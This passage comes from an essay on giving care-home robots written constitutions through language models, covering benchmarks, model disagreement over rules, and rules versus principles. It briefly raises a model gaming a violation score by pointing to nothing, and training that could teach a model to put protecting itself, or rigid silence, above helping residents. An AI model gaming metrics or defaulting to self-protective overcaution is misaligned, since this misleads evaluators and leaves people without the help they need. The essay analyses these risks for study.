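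A model could get a perfect violation score by pointing to nothing. Jindal and colleagues found that their training had no significant effect on how accurately the model pointed, so it probably hadn't just made the model point less. A bigger limitation for norms is that they dropped pictures and injury scenarios on which their human raters didn't sufficiently agree. This gives the benchmark clear answers, but it removes the cases in which a community hasn't settled what a rule means.

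More recent models seem to do better. Hansen and Xu (2026) report that Gemini Robotics ER 2, Google DeepMind's latest reasoning model for robots, follows written physical constraints better than its predecessor and other leading models. They also found that it stops a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. Google DeepMind (2026) describes the model's compliance with its general content policies as similar to that of Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the gains seem specific to physical safety. The developer ran these evaluations on its own commercial product, so independent tests would carry more weight.

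The same release included another successor to the benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), it measures whether a model refuses unsafe tool calls (requests to run another program, such as the one that moves the robot), can predict whether a task is possible, and asks a person to step in when it is uncertain. Asking matters as much as obeying here, because a model that can't tell whether Ada is resting shouldn't get full credit for a lucky guess.

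### Different models, different readings

Two robots with the same constitution may behave differently if they run on different models. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats written rules for AI somewhat as lawyers treat statutes. It compares language models' judgements of cases when they are given no advice on interpretation with their judgements when told to read the rule broadly or narrowly. Without advice, most models' judgements were closer to the broad reading, but this depended on both the model and the rule.

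Most models tended to give narrow readings of a rule about being ethical and avoiding toxicity, racism, sexism and other harm, and of a rule against offending non-western cultural traditions. Readings were mostly broad for rules about minimising existential risks to humanity and about supporting life, liberty and personal security.

Both rules that the models interpreted narrowly tell them what harm to avoid, while the other two mainly set aims to pursue. This is close to the reverse of the cautious default, which is to read prohibitions broadly. Four rules chosen as exceptions or extremes can't establish a pattern, but they do show that a developer can't assume a model will interpret every rule with equal caution.

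In the care home, a broad reading of "resting" might include someone doing a crossword, while a narrow one might cover only sleep. If the home replaced its robot's language model with a newer one, the robot could switch from one reading to the other even though its written rules stayed the same.

A single model can also give different answers to the same question, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose the robot queries a model each time it passes Ada napping in her armchair, and the model has a 90% chance each time of answering that the norm covers her nap. The chance that the robot is quiet on all of its next ten trips is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Storing the first answer would make the robot consistent, but could also make a mistake permanent, as happened in the cooking system with a library.

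Disagreement between models can, however, help reveal problems in written rules. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tests model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their language models should behave. It compares the responses of twelve leading models to more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model has to favour one value over another. Where the models disagreed strongly, violations of the specification were 5 to 13 times as frequent. The test also revealed principles that contradict each other, wording that allows several interpretations, and rules too coarse to separate better responses from worse ones.

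A care home could try something similar before a robot arrives. Staff could give several models the nurse's sentence and a few hundred invented situations, then discuss the situations where the models' answers differ. This would probably reveal the crossword and armchair cases quickly.

It would miss a good deal too. Suppose models disagree strongly about one situation in ten, and violations are 5 times as common there. The share of all violations that occur in those situations is

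(0.1 × 5) / (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 36%

With violations 13 times as common, the share is about 59%, so even in the better case about four in ten violations would come from situations in which the models had mostly agreed. Models that learned from similar text can easily share a wrong assumption, and none of them has information about Ada's wake-up call.

The choice of model also affects how much harm a robot does overall. *LEASH* (2026) introduces RoboRisk, a safety benchmark for robots that plan and act using general-purpose models, and reports harm rates from 9.06% to 76.92% across six models. That range reflects differences in seeing and planning as well as in interpreting instructions. *LEASH* proposes a separate safety layer that developers can add to nearly any such robot, whichever model it uses. The layer would make the robot's behaviour depend less on the model, at least for the hazards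 it covers.

### Detailed rules or general principles

Whoever writes a constitution has to decide how detailed to make it. The nurse could write that the robot must not vacuum in the bedroom corridor between one and three, must not speak above a whisper there, and must ignore both rules in a fire. Or she could write that residents should be able to rest undisturbed unless someone's safety or the residents' own wishes require otherwise.

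The main advantage of detailed rules is that people can predict and check what a robot will do. Anyone with a clock can tell whether the robot broke the rule about vacuuming, and two models will rarely give different answers. Sermanet and colleagues also see a strength of written constitutions in the fact that people can read and modify them. People can read and modify principles too, but the effect of changing a detailed rule is easier to predict. Another argument for detail is the finding that some specifications are too coarse to separate good responses from bad ones.

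In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic explained why it prefers principles to rules. It accepts that clear rules are more transparent and predictable, and make a model harder to manipulate. But situations often arise that rules don't cover, and following rules rigidly can defeat their purpose. Anthropic therefore generally tries to develop a model's judgement and to explain the rules it does impose. It keeps firm rules mainly for cases where mistakes would have severe consequences or where the model's judgement may not be reliable enough.

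Anthropic's second reason concerns training. A model trained to recommend professional help whenever someone raises an emotional topic, even when this doesn't serve the person, might learn more generally that protecting itself matters more than helping. This worry applies less to AutoRT, whose language model only received the rules in a prompt. It would apply to a robot trained to be silent near anyone with closed eyes, since it might learn to put silence above the residents' welfare.

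The AutoRT experiment doesn't show whether broad or specific rules work better. Its constitution contained both broad rules adapted from Asimov and specific ones about sharp objects, but Ahn and colleagues added or removed the whole set at once, so the effects of the two kinds can't be separated. Sermanet and colleagues compared constitutions of different lengths to explore the trade-off between generality and specificity, but a benchmark built around physical safety can't establish the right balance for norms about noise or privacy.

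In a care home, how much to write down probably depends on what the model could have learned from text. It could not have learned the home's rest hours, what its staff think of low-power vacuuming, or which resident wants a wake-up call, so those are worth writing down in detail. General practice, such as lowering one's voice near a sleeping person or not shining a lamp in her face, appears often in its training text, so a principle and the reason for it may be enough for the model to apply that practice.

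The nurse should still write down rules for emergencies, such as waking people in a fire. A model will almost certainly have learned this already, but a single misreading could do great harm. Ahn and colleagues warn that a prompt can't guarantee that a language model will follow its instructions, so they also kept conventional safety controls on their robots and had people watch them.
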